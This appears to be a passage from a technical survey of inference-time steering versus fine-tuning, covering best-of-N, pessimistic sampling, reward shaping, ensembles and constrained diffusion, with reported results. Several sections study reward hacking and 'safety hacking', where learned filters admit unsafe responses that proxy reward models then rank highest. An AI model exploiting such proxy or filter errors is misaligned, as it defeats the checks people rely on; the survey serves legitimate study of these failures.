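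*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-N is also close to the tilted target. The paper's variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra samples and keeps the best. When the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilted target with the same average score. Sampling from the tilted target by a better method should therefore produce much the same hacking.

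### When more samples lower the true reward

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any method with a strength setting, such as N in best-of-N sampling, that raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if the average true reward is lower beyond some setting than at it, even though the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They call that setting the hacking threshold.

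For example, let an output's true reward equal its rank u, except in the top 5% of the ranking, where the true reward is zero.

| N | Average proxy rank | Average true reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The hacking threshold is N = 4. Exact sampling from the tilted target, with u as the reward, follows the same pattern. The true reward peaks at 0.59 when λ is about 4.5 and falls to 0.33 at λ = 20.

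This rise and fall occurs when the proxy is informative overall but wrong about the outputs it ranks highest. Going from one sample to two raises the average true reward exactly when true reward and proxy rank are positively correlated across the base model's outputs. For large N, nearly all selected outputs are close to the top of the proxy ranking, so if true reward falls as proxy rank rises there, extra samples must eventually lower the average.

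The average true reward can have more than one turning point as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result that rules this out for any bounded true reward. For example, if the true reward at proxy rank u is 0.2 + u − 1.5u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, best-of-N averages 0.57 for N = 1, 0.63 for N = 2 and 0.08 for N = 90, then rises to 0.17 for N = 1,000. A single peak is guaranteed only under extra conditions, such as when the true reward rises along the proxy ranking to some point and falls after it.

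Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-N it solves

∫ r_true(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0,

using a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). There the best λ is the one at which true reward and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. Because the curve can have a second turning point, it is safer to plot it than to trust the first solution. In the example above, N = 90 also solves the equation, and it is the worst choice available.

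In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries for one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward at the top of the ranking. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more samples.

A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger reward model, which served as the true reward. In some runs, the researchers corrupted 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking appeared, an ordinary search over settings was enough to find a good value of N or λ. No steering was best when the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout.

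HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true scores at least once, for calibration. These might come from a reward model that is too slow for routine use. HedgeTune also chooses one setting from pooled data, although hacking can start at different points for different prompts.

### Coverage and the cost of a larger N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how good any selection method can be when the proxy reward has a known average error. It defines ε² as the mean squared difference between the proxy and true reward over the base model's own outputs. A trained reward model may have a small ε and still be badly wrong about outputs the base model rarely produces.

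The quantity that connects the two is the average amplification of a steered distribution q,

M(q) = Σ q(x)² / p(x),

which is the average factor by which q multiplies the base probability of the outputs it returns. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average proxy error under q is at most √M(q) × ε. For the conditional target, M is 1/Z, the inverse of coverage. If good answers make up 1% of the base distribution, steering entirely onto them has M = 100 and can magnify the average error tenfold.

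For best-of-N, M is N² / (2N − 1), or about N/2. Going from 16 samples to 8,192 raises the KL divergence only from 1.84 to 8.0 nats, but it raises M from 8 to 4,096. KL averages the logarithm of the amplification, so a few outputs can become thousands of times more likely without raising it much.

Huang and colleagues compare the selected output's true reward with that of a better distribution q*, such as one restricted to good answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on best-of-N's shortfall is

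M(q*) / N + √N × ε.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second term grows because the pool is also more likely to contain an answer that the proxy overrates. They prove that the loss in the second term can occur by constructing problems on which best-of-N loses about this much.

Best-of-N can produce reward-hacked outputs even if the proxy misjudges only one output. Suppose the base model produces a bad output with probability 0.001, and the proxy gives it the top score of 1 although its true reward is 0. If the proxy scores everything else correctly, its mean squared error under the base model, ε², is only 0.001. Best-of-N returns the bad output 1.6% of the time for N = 16, but 63% of the time for N = 1,000.

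Even with an ideal N, best-of-N guarantees only a shortfall of at most about (M(q*) ε²)^(1/3), while no method can guarantee less than about (M(q*) ε²)^(1/2). If M(q*) ε² is 0.001, these bounds are 0.10 and 0.03. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when q* doesn't favour any output much more than its average, as happens when answers are simply right or wrong.

### Pessimism

To close the gap, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which is M(q) − 1. They call the method inference-time pessimism, because it discounts high scores on outputs that the base model rarely produces. Its target is

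p(x) × max{(r(x) − c) / β, 0},

where r is the proxy reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and c makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, while in the tilted target it grows exponentially. The sampler estimates c from N draws and then accepts or rejects draws according to their weights.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the method can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 that factor is 11, so the bad output in the example above appears at most 1.1% of the time, however many samples the method draws. With the best β, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the limit for any method. More samples can still lower the true reward if the method was doing better than its guarantee, but not below the guarantee. Choosing the best β requires ε and M(q*), which engineers usually don't know.

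The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to unsteered Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and a multiple-choice test of mathematics and chemistry (MMLU). The reward models range from 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N / pessimism | MATH: best-of-N / pessimism | MMLU: best-of-N / pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 / 0.9 | 3.3 / 3.4 | −5.6 / −0.7 |
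| Gemma-RM | 4.1 / 5.6 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 7.6 / 14.3 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 / 12.0 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 25.4 / 24.5 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 / 12.4 | 21.7 / 26.7 | 16.2 / 21.1 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N gave worse answers than no steering. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, since Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect the gains were small because every answer was either right or wrong, and in theory best-of-N does well in that case.

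Caution also gives up useful gains when the proxy is good. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the right amount of caution depends on how closely scores cluster near the maximum. They model the gap between a score and the maximum of 1 with a parameter κ, so that the chance of a gap below g is g^(1/κ). At κ = 0.5, only one output in 10,000 scores within 0.01 of the maximum and the average score is 0.33, so searching for rare high scorers can gain a lot. At κ = 5, 40% of outputs score that high and the average is already 0.83. Searching for higher scores then gains little proxy reward but still increases exposure to the proxy's errors.

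Hsu and colleagues estimate κ separately for each prompt and use it to move between a KL-like and a χ²-like penalty. They report better results than fixed strategies in mathematics, reasoning and preference tests. However, κ describes only the proxy scores, so it cannot be used to tell whether the highest scores are correct.

### Constraints that are themselves learned

A parser or a collision checker can test a constraint exactly. Safety constraints on text usually have no such test, so engineers train a classifier to filter responses and then use a reward model to rank those that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term safety hacking for selecting a response that passes the filter but is unsafe.

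Steering produces a reward-hacked output only when the filter admits an unsafe response and the reward model scores it above every safe candidate. Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of being an unsafe response that passes the filter and outscores every possible safe one. Best-of-N selects such a response whenever it samples one, so the chance of an unsafe output is at least 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. The filter's average accuracy has little effect on this chance. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which both models' errors become arbitrarily small, but drawing about 1/p samples, where p is the probability of the unsafe responses, still makes an unsafe selection likely.

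Selection can favor unsafe responses even when the reward model scores safe ones higher on average. In their toy problem, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe responses had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model was right on average for both groups, but its random error was five times as large for the unsafe one. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the rate of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, because the largest errors were in the unsafe group.

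For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, a reward model ranked those that passed, and the HarmBench classifier judged whether the selected response was safe. The table shows how often the classifier judged the selected response unsafe.

| Reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | Of which: no safe candidate passed | Of which: unsafe outscored safe |
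|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Both reward models ranked the same filtered responses, with the same safety labels, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from ranking. In larger pools, it was less common for every candidate that passed the filter to be unsafe. But Beaver's top score increasingly went to an unsafe candidate, while Skywork's more often went to a safe one.

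Beaver's proxy reward rose with N, but a separate judge, GPT-5 mini, rated the selected responses as worse overall. A different filter gave the same pattern with a smaller increase. The safety labels come from a classifier that makes mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain. Skywork's result doesn't guarantee safety for a larger N, since rarer unsafe responses could still outscore the safe ones.

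Limiting divergence controls only part of the problem. If a fraction κ of the responses that pass the filter is unsafe, and a selection method has average amplification M relative to the responses that pass, its unsafe rate differs from κ by at most

√((M − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

This bound holds for any N, so limiting M keeps the unsafe rate from approaching 100% as N grows. The bound is loose, however, and allows an unsafe rate of up to 11% when κ = 1% and M = 2. At M = 1, the method picks a passing response at random, and the rate is exactly κ. A limit on divergence cannot by itself reduce the rate below κ, because it contains no information about which of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe.

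Limiting divergence also limits useful selection. With Skywork at N = 256, plain ranking lowered the rate of unsafe selections from 9.1% to 6.8%, while a χ²-penalised version of the procedure lowered it only to 8.7%. With Beaver, the same penalty helped because it also kept the rate closer to where it started.

Wachi and colleagues recommend improving the filter, limiting divergence, and choosing reward models by how they score the best safe and unsafe responses, not only by average accuracy. Their theory assumes independent samples that the system filters and ranks once. Methods that repeatedly steer unfinished outputs towards a high score, such as sequential Monte Carlo or tree search, might amplify a filter's mistakes more, but they didn't test this.

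### Bounding the reward

Another way to limit amplification is to bound the score. If the reward lies between 0 and B, tilting multiplies any output's probability by at most exp(λB), and the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most λB. In the example with five-point errors, limiting the flawed answers' lead to two points would cut their share at λ = 1 from 60% to 7%. But the cap would also erase the lead of any answer that deserved its high score.

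Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, look for the best reward within such a bound. They start with the opposite problem: a truthful reward can be too weak to overcome the base model's tendencies. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With those values as rewards and λ = 1, the tilted target raises the neutral answer only to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 would raise it to 69%.

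The best bounded reward is provably a step function: responses that the user values above a threshold get the maximum reward, B, and those below it get 0. The threshold equals the average value that the steered model then achieves, and the method estimates it for each prompt from samples. In practice, the method smooths the step, because with a sharp one a tiny change in the score can make the reward jump.

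Their tests steer one token at a time, which requires scoring unfinished text. Controlled Decoding trains a network to predict the final reward from a partial response. ARGS scores each candidate token as if the response ended there. Both then raise the probability of tokens with high estimates. Neither method computes the lookahead function exactly, so their outputs can reflect errors in both the sampler and the reward. The table shows average rewards for Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit.

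| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Original | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smoothed step at the average score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Smoothed step at the best threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

Plain capping eliminated nearly all of the benefit of Controlled Decoding. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the cap giving the same score to every response that reaches it, which removes the distinctions among good responses.

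The scores in the table come from the same reward model that did the steering, so they cannot be used to detect reward hacking. As a partial check, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated the shaped version as better than or equal to the original in 67% of cases on average. The 67% includes ties, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than a 67% win rate would be. Diversity and coherence stayed about the same.

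The bound also protects less in token-level steering because the limit of λB applies to exact sampling of whole responses. A method that adjusts each token using an imperfect estimate between 0 and B can depart from the base model by up to λB at every token, and these departures add up over a long response. The experiments also used greedy decoding, which produces a single response rather than matching a distribution. Bounding the reward limits how far a bad response can outscore others, but the response still receives the maximum reward if the proxy places it above the threshold.

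### Ensembles and temperature

If a single score is unreliable, an engineer can combine several. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, multiply the probabilities from several models, each raised to its own power. With one base model and one reward, the target is

p(x)^α × exp(λ r(x)), rescaled to sum to one.

The power α acts as an inverse temperature. Values above 1 favour outputs that are already likely under the base model, which can counteract a misleading reward. The ordinary tilted target is faithful to p in that it preserves the odds between outputs with equal rewards, but setting α above 1 changes those odds. At α = 2, for example, base odds of three to one become nine to one.

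The method, SLOP, sets these powers by maximising the true reward on a small labelled set. Its first test used multiple-choice science questions with pictures. These have few possible answers, which allows exact sampling, so any failure came from the target, not the sampler. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The researchers added an artificial reward model and varied its accuracy.

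Following the reward alone worked only when the reward was accurate. Combining it with the base model, with powers set on 200 labelled questions, usually did better than using either alone, and the combination gave more weight to the base model as the reward got worse. Once the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly chance level, the best λ became negative because wrong answers now tended to get higher rewards. Without labelled answers, an engineer could not know when to reverse the sign.

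The second test combined four language models' judgments of answers to GSM8K problems. One of the four also generated the candidate answers. The table shows average accuracy over pools of 20 to 200 candidates. Best-of-N used whichever scoring rule turned out to work best.

| Model generating answers | No selection | Best-of-N | SLOP, highest combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
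| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The first two models gained about three percentage points over best-of-N. Much of the total improvement comes from using a stronger model to judge a weaker one's answers, since Phi-3.5 had by far the largest weight in both fitted combinations. When Phi-3.5 generated the answers, the ensemble had no advantage.

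Ensembles also help less when their members make the same mistakes. In the paper's simplified model of yes/no questions, four judges that are each right 84% of the time would together be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four are right only 90% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 92%. Reward models trained on similar preference data may well share their errors, and an output that exploits a shared error will score highly with all of them.

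## Can steering at inference replace training?

An engineer can use a reward or constraint to steer every output or to fine-tune the model once. Fine-tuning usually means reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Korbak and colleagues showed that if the algorithm also applies a penalty of KL/λ for departing from the base model, the best possible result is the tilted target. Perfect training and perfect steering would therefore produce the same distribution. In practice, both only approximate it, with different errors and different compute requirements.

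### One target, different errors

The KL-regularised objective equals a constant minus KL(q ‖ p_λ)/λ, so fine-tuning can at best reach the distribution closest to the tilted target among those the network can represent. Some steering methods have the same limit. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimise one steering vector per position for each prompt. Each vector is a list of numbers added to the language model's internal state just before it computes the next-token probabilities. These vectors generally can't produce the tilted target, because the vector at a given position is the same whatever text the model has generated so far.

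Suppose a model writes a letter, A or B, and then a digit, 1 or 2, choosing each by an independent fair coin toss. The reward is 1 for A1 and B2 and 0 otherwise. At λ = 4, the tilted target gives A1 and B2 a probability of 49% each. A steering vector shifts the odds of the digits equally after A and after B, so it cannot make the digit depend on the letter. Each vector that maximises the KL-regularised objective gives one of the two good answers a probability of about 96% and the other almost none. The model loses nearly all its variety even though the reward is right and the KL penalty applies. A fine-tuned network is far more flexible, so it should lose less variety, but it optimises the same objective.

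Entesari and colleagues penalise each steering vector by how much it changes the token probabilities, which limits the damage from strong steering. In six of seven combinations of model and task, the best response their method found had the highest average reward, and diversity was comparable to best-of-N. This result does not show how closely the method's outputs match the tilted target. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) has no fixed limit on how closely it can match that target, but it may need an impractical number of particles.

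### Who pays, and when

Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and a training run, but afterwards each output takes the same computation as before. Steering often requires only access to the model's sampling process, as Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*. But every output then takes more computation, roughly 16 times as much with 16 particles, for as long as the system is in use.

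Their own method does part of that computation before generation. It learns the lookahead function once from recorded runs of the base model, then uses it during generation to accept or reject each denoising step. In a two-dimensional test, it achieved rewards similar to best-of-N with one seventh of the model queries. On a diffusion language model, the saving was 20–40%.

A training run also commits the engineer to particular choices. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that post-training has to be repeated for every model, reward and version. A robot that meets a new obstacle cannot wait for that. The strength λ is another choice that training fixes, and a sweep over several values means several runs. *DeRaDiff* avoids the sweep for diffusion models by training once and adjusting the strength during sampling. The algebra behind this kind of adjustment is short:

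p^(1−s) × p_λ^s ∝ p × exp(sλ r).

Blending the base model with the fine-tuned one in proportion s therefore gives the tilted target at strength sλ. Like classifier-free guidance, blending noisy states one step at a time is approximate, because it averages over the possible final outputs before raising to a power instead of after.

### What training can add

Steering can only reweight outputs the base model can already produce. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same restriction in principle, since its target gives no probability to outputs that have zero probability under the base model. It also has to find rewarded outputs by sampling. But once it finds a few, training makes the model produce them more often, so the next round of samples covers the rewarded outputs better.

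New demonstrations can teach behaviour that the old data lacked. In robot tests by Huang, Chang and colleagues, for example, a safety filter nearly eliminated successes, and retraining on paths around an obstacle restored them.

Training also suits models that generate in a few large steps. Guidance and projection rely on many small corrections adding up. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integration Matters* that with few steps each correction has to be larger, which can push a sample into states where the network's estimates are unreliable.

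### Training can lose variety too

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion with PickScore, a learned measure of human preference. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each image against others for the same prompt, and DRIFT is their extension of it. In the table, "variety" is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images, and recall estimates how much of the base model's range remains. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

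| Training | SD 1.5: variety | SD 1.5: recall | SD 1.5: reward | SD 3.5: variety | SD 3.5: recall | SD 3.5: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 72.7 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 36.9 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 36.2 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.7 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 39.1 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| DRIFT | 44.9 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 44.0 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

Ordinary GRPO roughly halved the variety, and the KL penalty recovered only a little of what was lost. Liu and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the tilted target narrows as λ grows, until only the top-scoring image is left. The other is that the model learns only from outputs it still generates, so it gets little correction for those it has stopped producing.

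The obstacle example illustrates the second explanation. With the centre blocked, the policy should go right 25% of the time. If it goes right with probability w, the expected correction to its log-odds is proportional to w(1 − w) times the gap between its log-odds and the correct ones. This is 0.099 at w = 10% but only 0.006 at w = 0.1%, although the second policy is much further from the target. A batch of 64 runs from the second policy has a 94% chance of containing no run that goes right.

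The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, because they include no exact samples from the tilted target. The objective itself may account for some of the lost variety. DRIFT adds a reward for differing from other images in the same group, among other changes. It scored higher than GRPO on both reward and variety, but its variety was still about 40% below the base model's.

### Flawed rewards do damage in training as well

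In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro-1B with several rewards. One measured human preference, one used an object detector to check for the requested objects, and one used a vision-language model to judge the match to the prompt. The preference reward led to garish, oversaturated pictures, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. The other two led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Under every reward, including a combination of preference and object detection, the model produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

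To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with such a fault. The preference reward scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 58% for the object detector, 56% for the prompt-matching reward, and 68% for the best of the eight existing rewards they tested. Steering with these rewards would have the same problem. Given one of these pairs, best-of-2 with the preference reward would return the faulty picture almost half the time. But best-of-2 can move only 0.19 nats from the base model, while thousands of training steps can move much further.

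Hong and colleagues then built an extra reward by prompting a vision-language model to judge whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, using an instruction refined on about 200 labelled images. This reward picked the clean image 80% of the time. Adding it to the preference reward raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score somewhat. The original model scored 0.36 for realism, so training on the flawed preference reward alone had improved the average image by that measure, even though it also led to reward hacking.

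### A direct comparison under one reward

*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces DAS, an SMC method for diffusion models that uses tempering. The paper reports target rewards comparable to or better than those of fine-tuning, with diversity preserved. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares DAS with its own method, DAV, so the comparison is unlikely to favour DAS. All methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and were optimised for aesthetic score. The preference model ImageReward served as a check because no method optimised it.

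| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT (training with reward gradients) | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS (steering) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV (training on steered samples) | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV, also steered at generation | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

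DAS and DRaFT reached the same aesthetic score, but DRaFT lost almost a third of the diversity and most of its ImageReward, while DAS lost neither. This is good evidence that steering can replace some kinds of fine-tuning. However, the methods used different amounts of computation per image, and the comparison covers only one reward on one fairly old model. The DDPO and DRaFT results also come from each method's last checkpoint before over-optimisation, so a different stopping point would give a different trade-off.

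DAV puts the results of steering into the model's weights. It searches for high-reward samples using gradient guidance and importance sampling, trains the model to make them more likely, and repeats. The training step minimises KL(steered samples ‖ model), which heavily penalises the model for missing any kind of sample that the search found. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises such gaps much less. After training, DAV's model needs no search at generation time, although searching again raised the score further.

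Repeating DAV's rounds also changes its target. If every round were exact, two rounds at strength λ would give the tilted target at strength 2λ, and further rounds would keep narrowing it. The version with a KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. It preserved more diversity and had a higher ImageReward, but its aesthetic score was about a point lower.

### Training a model to meet a constraint

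Training can replace run-time constraint correction or make it gentler. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) does the latter with a method called MBM++. Like guidance, MBM++ computes the constraint's gradient at the clean estimate. It feeds that gradient to a small trainable network, called a bridge embedding, which adjusts the input of the frozen base model. It also corrects the model's output with a multiple of the same gradient. Because the embedding trains with the ordinary denoising loss while this correction is active, it can learn to compensate for the correction's side effects.

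A weakness of MBM++ is that it trains on states made by adding noise to real examples, which already satisfy the constraint. At low noise, the model's estimate of the clean example nearly always satisfies it too, so the gradient is close to zero. But during generation, the model's own errors lead to violations that were rare in training.

The same group's later method, IMCD, runs the whole generation process during training. It measures violations in the finished sample and passes the gradient back through every step. It keeps the denoising loss so that samples still resemble the data, and it learns how strong each correction should be.

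The table compares these methods on two tasks. In one, ten balls bounce around a box and must not overlap. In the other, the model predicts three seconds of traffic, and the cars must stay on the road. MPGD is gradient guidance, used here without its usual projection step, and DPOK is reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Fidelity is based on a bound on log-likelihood, so higher is better. Jumps and energy errors should be close to those of real trajectories.

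| Method | Balls: overlaps | Balls: fidelity | Balls: largest jump | Balls: energy error | Traffic: off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.82% | −21.7 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 9.03% |
| MPGD | 0.00% | −27.0 | 8.6 | 29.7 | 3.78% |
| MBM++ | 0.00% | −22.8 | 10.3 | 41.1 | 3.73% |
| DPOK | 1.69% | −53.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.45% |
| IMCD | 0.01% | −22.9 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.30% |
| Real trajectories | 0.00% | – | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.00% |

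Guidance eliminated the overlaps by making the balls jerk out of each other's way. MBM++ scored better on fidelity, but its balls jumped even more, so training with the constraint was not enough by itself. IMCD nearly eliminated the overlaps while keeping the motion smooth, which supports training on the model's own generated states. DPOK's motion was also smooth, but it had drifted far from the data, and its best traffic forecasts were about 19 times further from the real paths than IMCD's.

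IMCD still uses steering. It computes a constraint gradient at every step, so it needs a differentiable constraint and some extra computation. Compared with the base model, it reduced the variety of traffic forecasts about as much as guidance did. Part of that reduction may be correct, since some of the base model's forecasts left the road.

### Training with only a pass/fail test

*Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) avoids run-time correction. The user chooses a required pass rate, b, and the method looks for the distribution closest to the training data among those that pass at least that often. If the data pass less often than b, the ideal solution scales the probabilities of allowed outputs up to a total of b and those of the others down to a total of 1 − b. With b = 95%, the blocked-gap example becomes 71.25% left, 23.75% right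 and 5% centre. Left and right keep their ratio of three to one, and the distribution approaches the conditional target as b approaches 1.

A pass/fail test provides no gradient, so Huan and colleagues train a second network, a learned lookahead function, to predict from an unfinished sample whether the finished one will pass. The generative model then trains on its usual loss minus a multiple of the predicted pass rate, and the algorithm raises the multiple while the real pass rate is below b. They prove that the final pass rate falls short of b by at most a term that shrinks with the errors of the network and the optimisation, assuming that the network is flexible enough and the measured pass rates are exact.

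One test used points in 20 dimensions that had to lie inside a ball. Projection at every step always met the constraint, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.0257 from the correct distribution. Primal-dual training met it 99.8% of the time, with a distance of 0.0101. In eight dimensions, projection did almost as well as primal-dual training, with a distance of 0.0200 compared with 0.0172. The larger gap in 20 dimensions is consistent with projection's tendency to pile samples up on the boundary.

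Another test required samples to obey the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation within a tolerance. Samples from an ordinary flow model passed 14% of the time even though all its training data passed, while primal-dual training reached 98%. When only 39% of the data passed, discarding the failures before training gave a pass rate of 33%, compared with 90% for primal-dual training. Filtering the training data is therefore a poor substitute for training on the constraint. At most 6% of samples from PCFM, a projection-based method, passed. However, PCFM needs a differentiable distance to the allowed set, and the test treated the equation solver as non-differentiable, so this result is little evidence of how well projection works where it applies.

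### Training first, then rejecting

A 98% pass rate doesn't guarantee that every output will satisfy the constraint. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning never brings a token's probability to exactly zero, so a language model can always produce a forbidden text. They also prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, no autoregressive model can match the conditional target in every case. In their construction, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed answer, and the constraint accepts only correct answers. A model that matched the conditional target would give zero probability to any puzzle without a solution, so anyone could quickly tell whether a puzzle was solvable by reading the model's probabilities.

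Their method, GUARD, therefore combines training with rejection. It fine-tunes the base model into a new model q that approximates the conditional target, then draws from q until an output passes. The accepted outputs follow q_C, which is q restricted to the allowed set and rescaled. On that set, q equals q_C times the acceptance rate, so averaging log(p_C / q) over the conditional target p_C gives

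KL(p_C ‖ q) = KL(p_C ‖ q_C) − log(acceptance rate).

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so neither can exceed the left side, and reducing the left side tightens the limit on both. If training brings KL(p_C ‖ q) down to 0.5 nats, at least 61% of draws will pass, and the accepted outputs will be within 0.5 nats of the conditional target. In the obstacle example, a trained policy that goes left 60%, right 30% and centre 10% of the time has a total divergence of 0.12 nats. Rejection accounts for 0.105 of that. The remaining 0.016 is error in the accepted runs, which go left 67% of the time instead of 75%.

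GUARD's training algorithm samples from the current q and reduces KL(p_C ‖ q) directly. Starting with a prompt that asks for outputs meeting the constraint gives the algorithm enough valid outputs to learn from, and training then corrects the prompt's bias. For texts that had to contain "amazing", the acceptance rate rose almost 180-fold to about 41%, which cuts the average number of draws per accepted text from 435 to about 2.4. The accepted texts were nearly as varied as exact samples, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.372 against 0.365. For the stories with a cheerful ending, the acceptance rate rose about 60-fold.

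Training used about 800,000 samples in the "amazing" test. It then saves around 430 samples per text, so it reduces total sampling only after roughly 1,900 texts, and updating the weights takes additional compute. Below that number, plain rejection needs fewer samples and is also exact. For structured outputs, where plain rejection often accepts fewer than 1% of candidates, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* offers another exact method that needs no training.

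### What this means for alignment

Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD to keep language models within safety guidelines, even when users try to trick them. Safety training alone cannot guarantee this, for the reasons above. Rejection can enforce whatever the filter tests, but the acceptance rate depends on the prompt. If a user finds a prompt that nearly always produces forbidden answers, the sampler could keep drawing almost indefinitely. A practical system would need a limit on the number of draws and a fixed refusal to return when it reaches that limit.

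Steering also protects only the systems that use it. Someone with a copy of the weights can sample from the model without the filter, and any interface that omits the filter exposes the base distribution. Trained behaviour is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has it, although people who have the weights can also retrain them.

Combining training with a filter helps most when training contributes information that the filter lacks. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those while passing every safe answer. Then 1.1% of the answers that pass are harmful. Training the model to match the distribution of answers that pass this filter, as GUARD does, makes answers pass more often. But even a perfect match would leave 1.1% of the passing answers harmful, because that distribution includes the harmful answers that the filter misses, in the same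 proportion. Now suppose that training on separate evidence, such as human judgments, first cuts harmful answers from 10% to 1%. If the filter still catches 90% of those, 0.1% of the answers that pass are harmful.

Rewarding a model only for passing the filter is riskier than either. A harmful answer that the filter misses gets the full reward, so the reward does not discourage the model from producing more of them. A separate check used in neither training nor steering can reveal whether this is happening.
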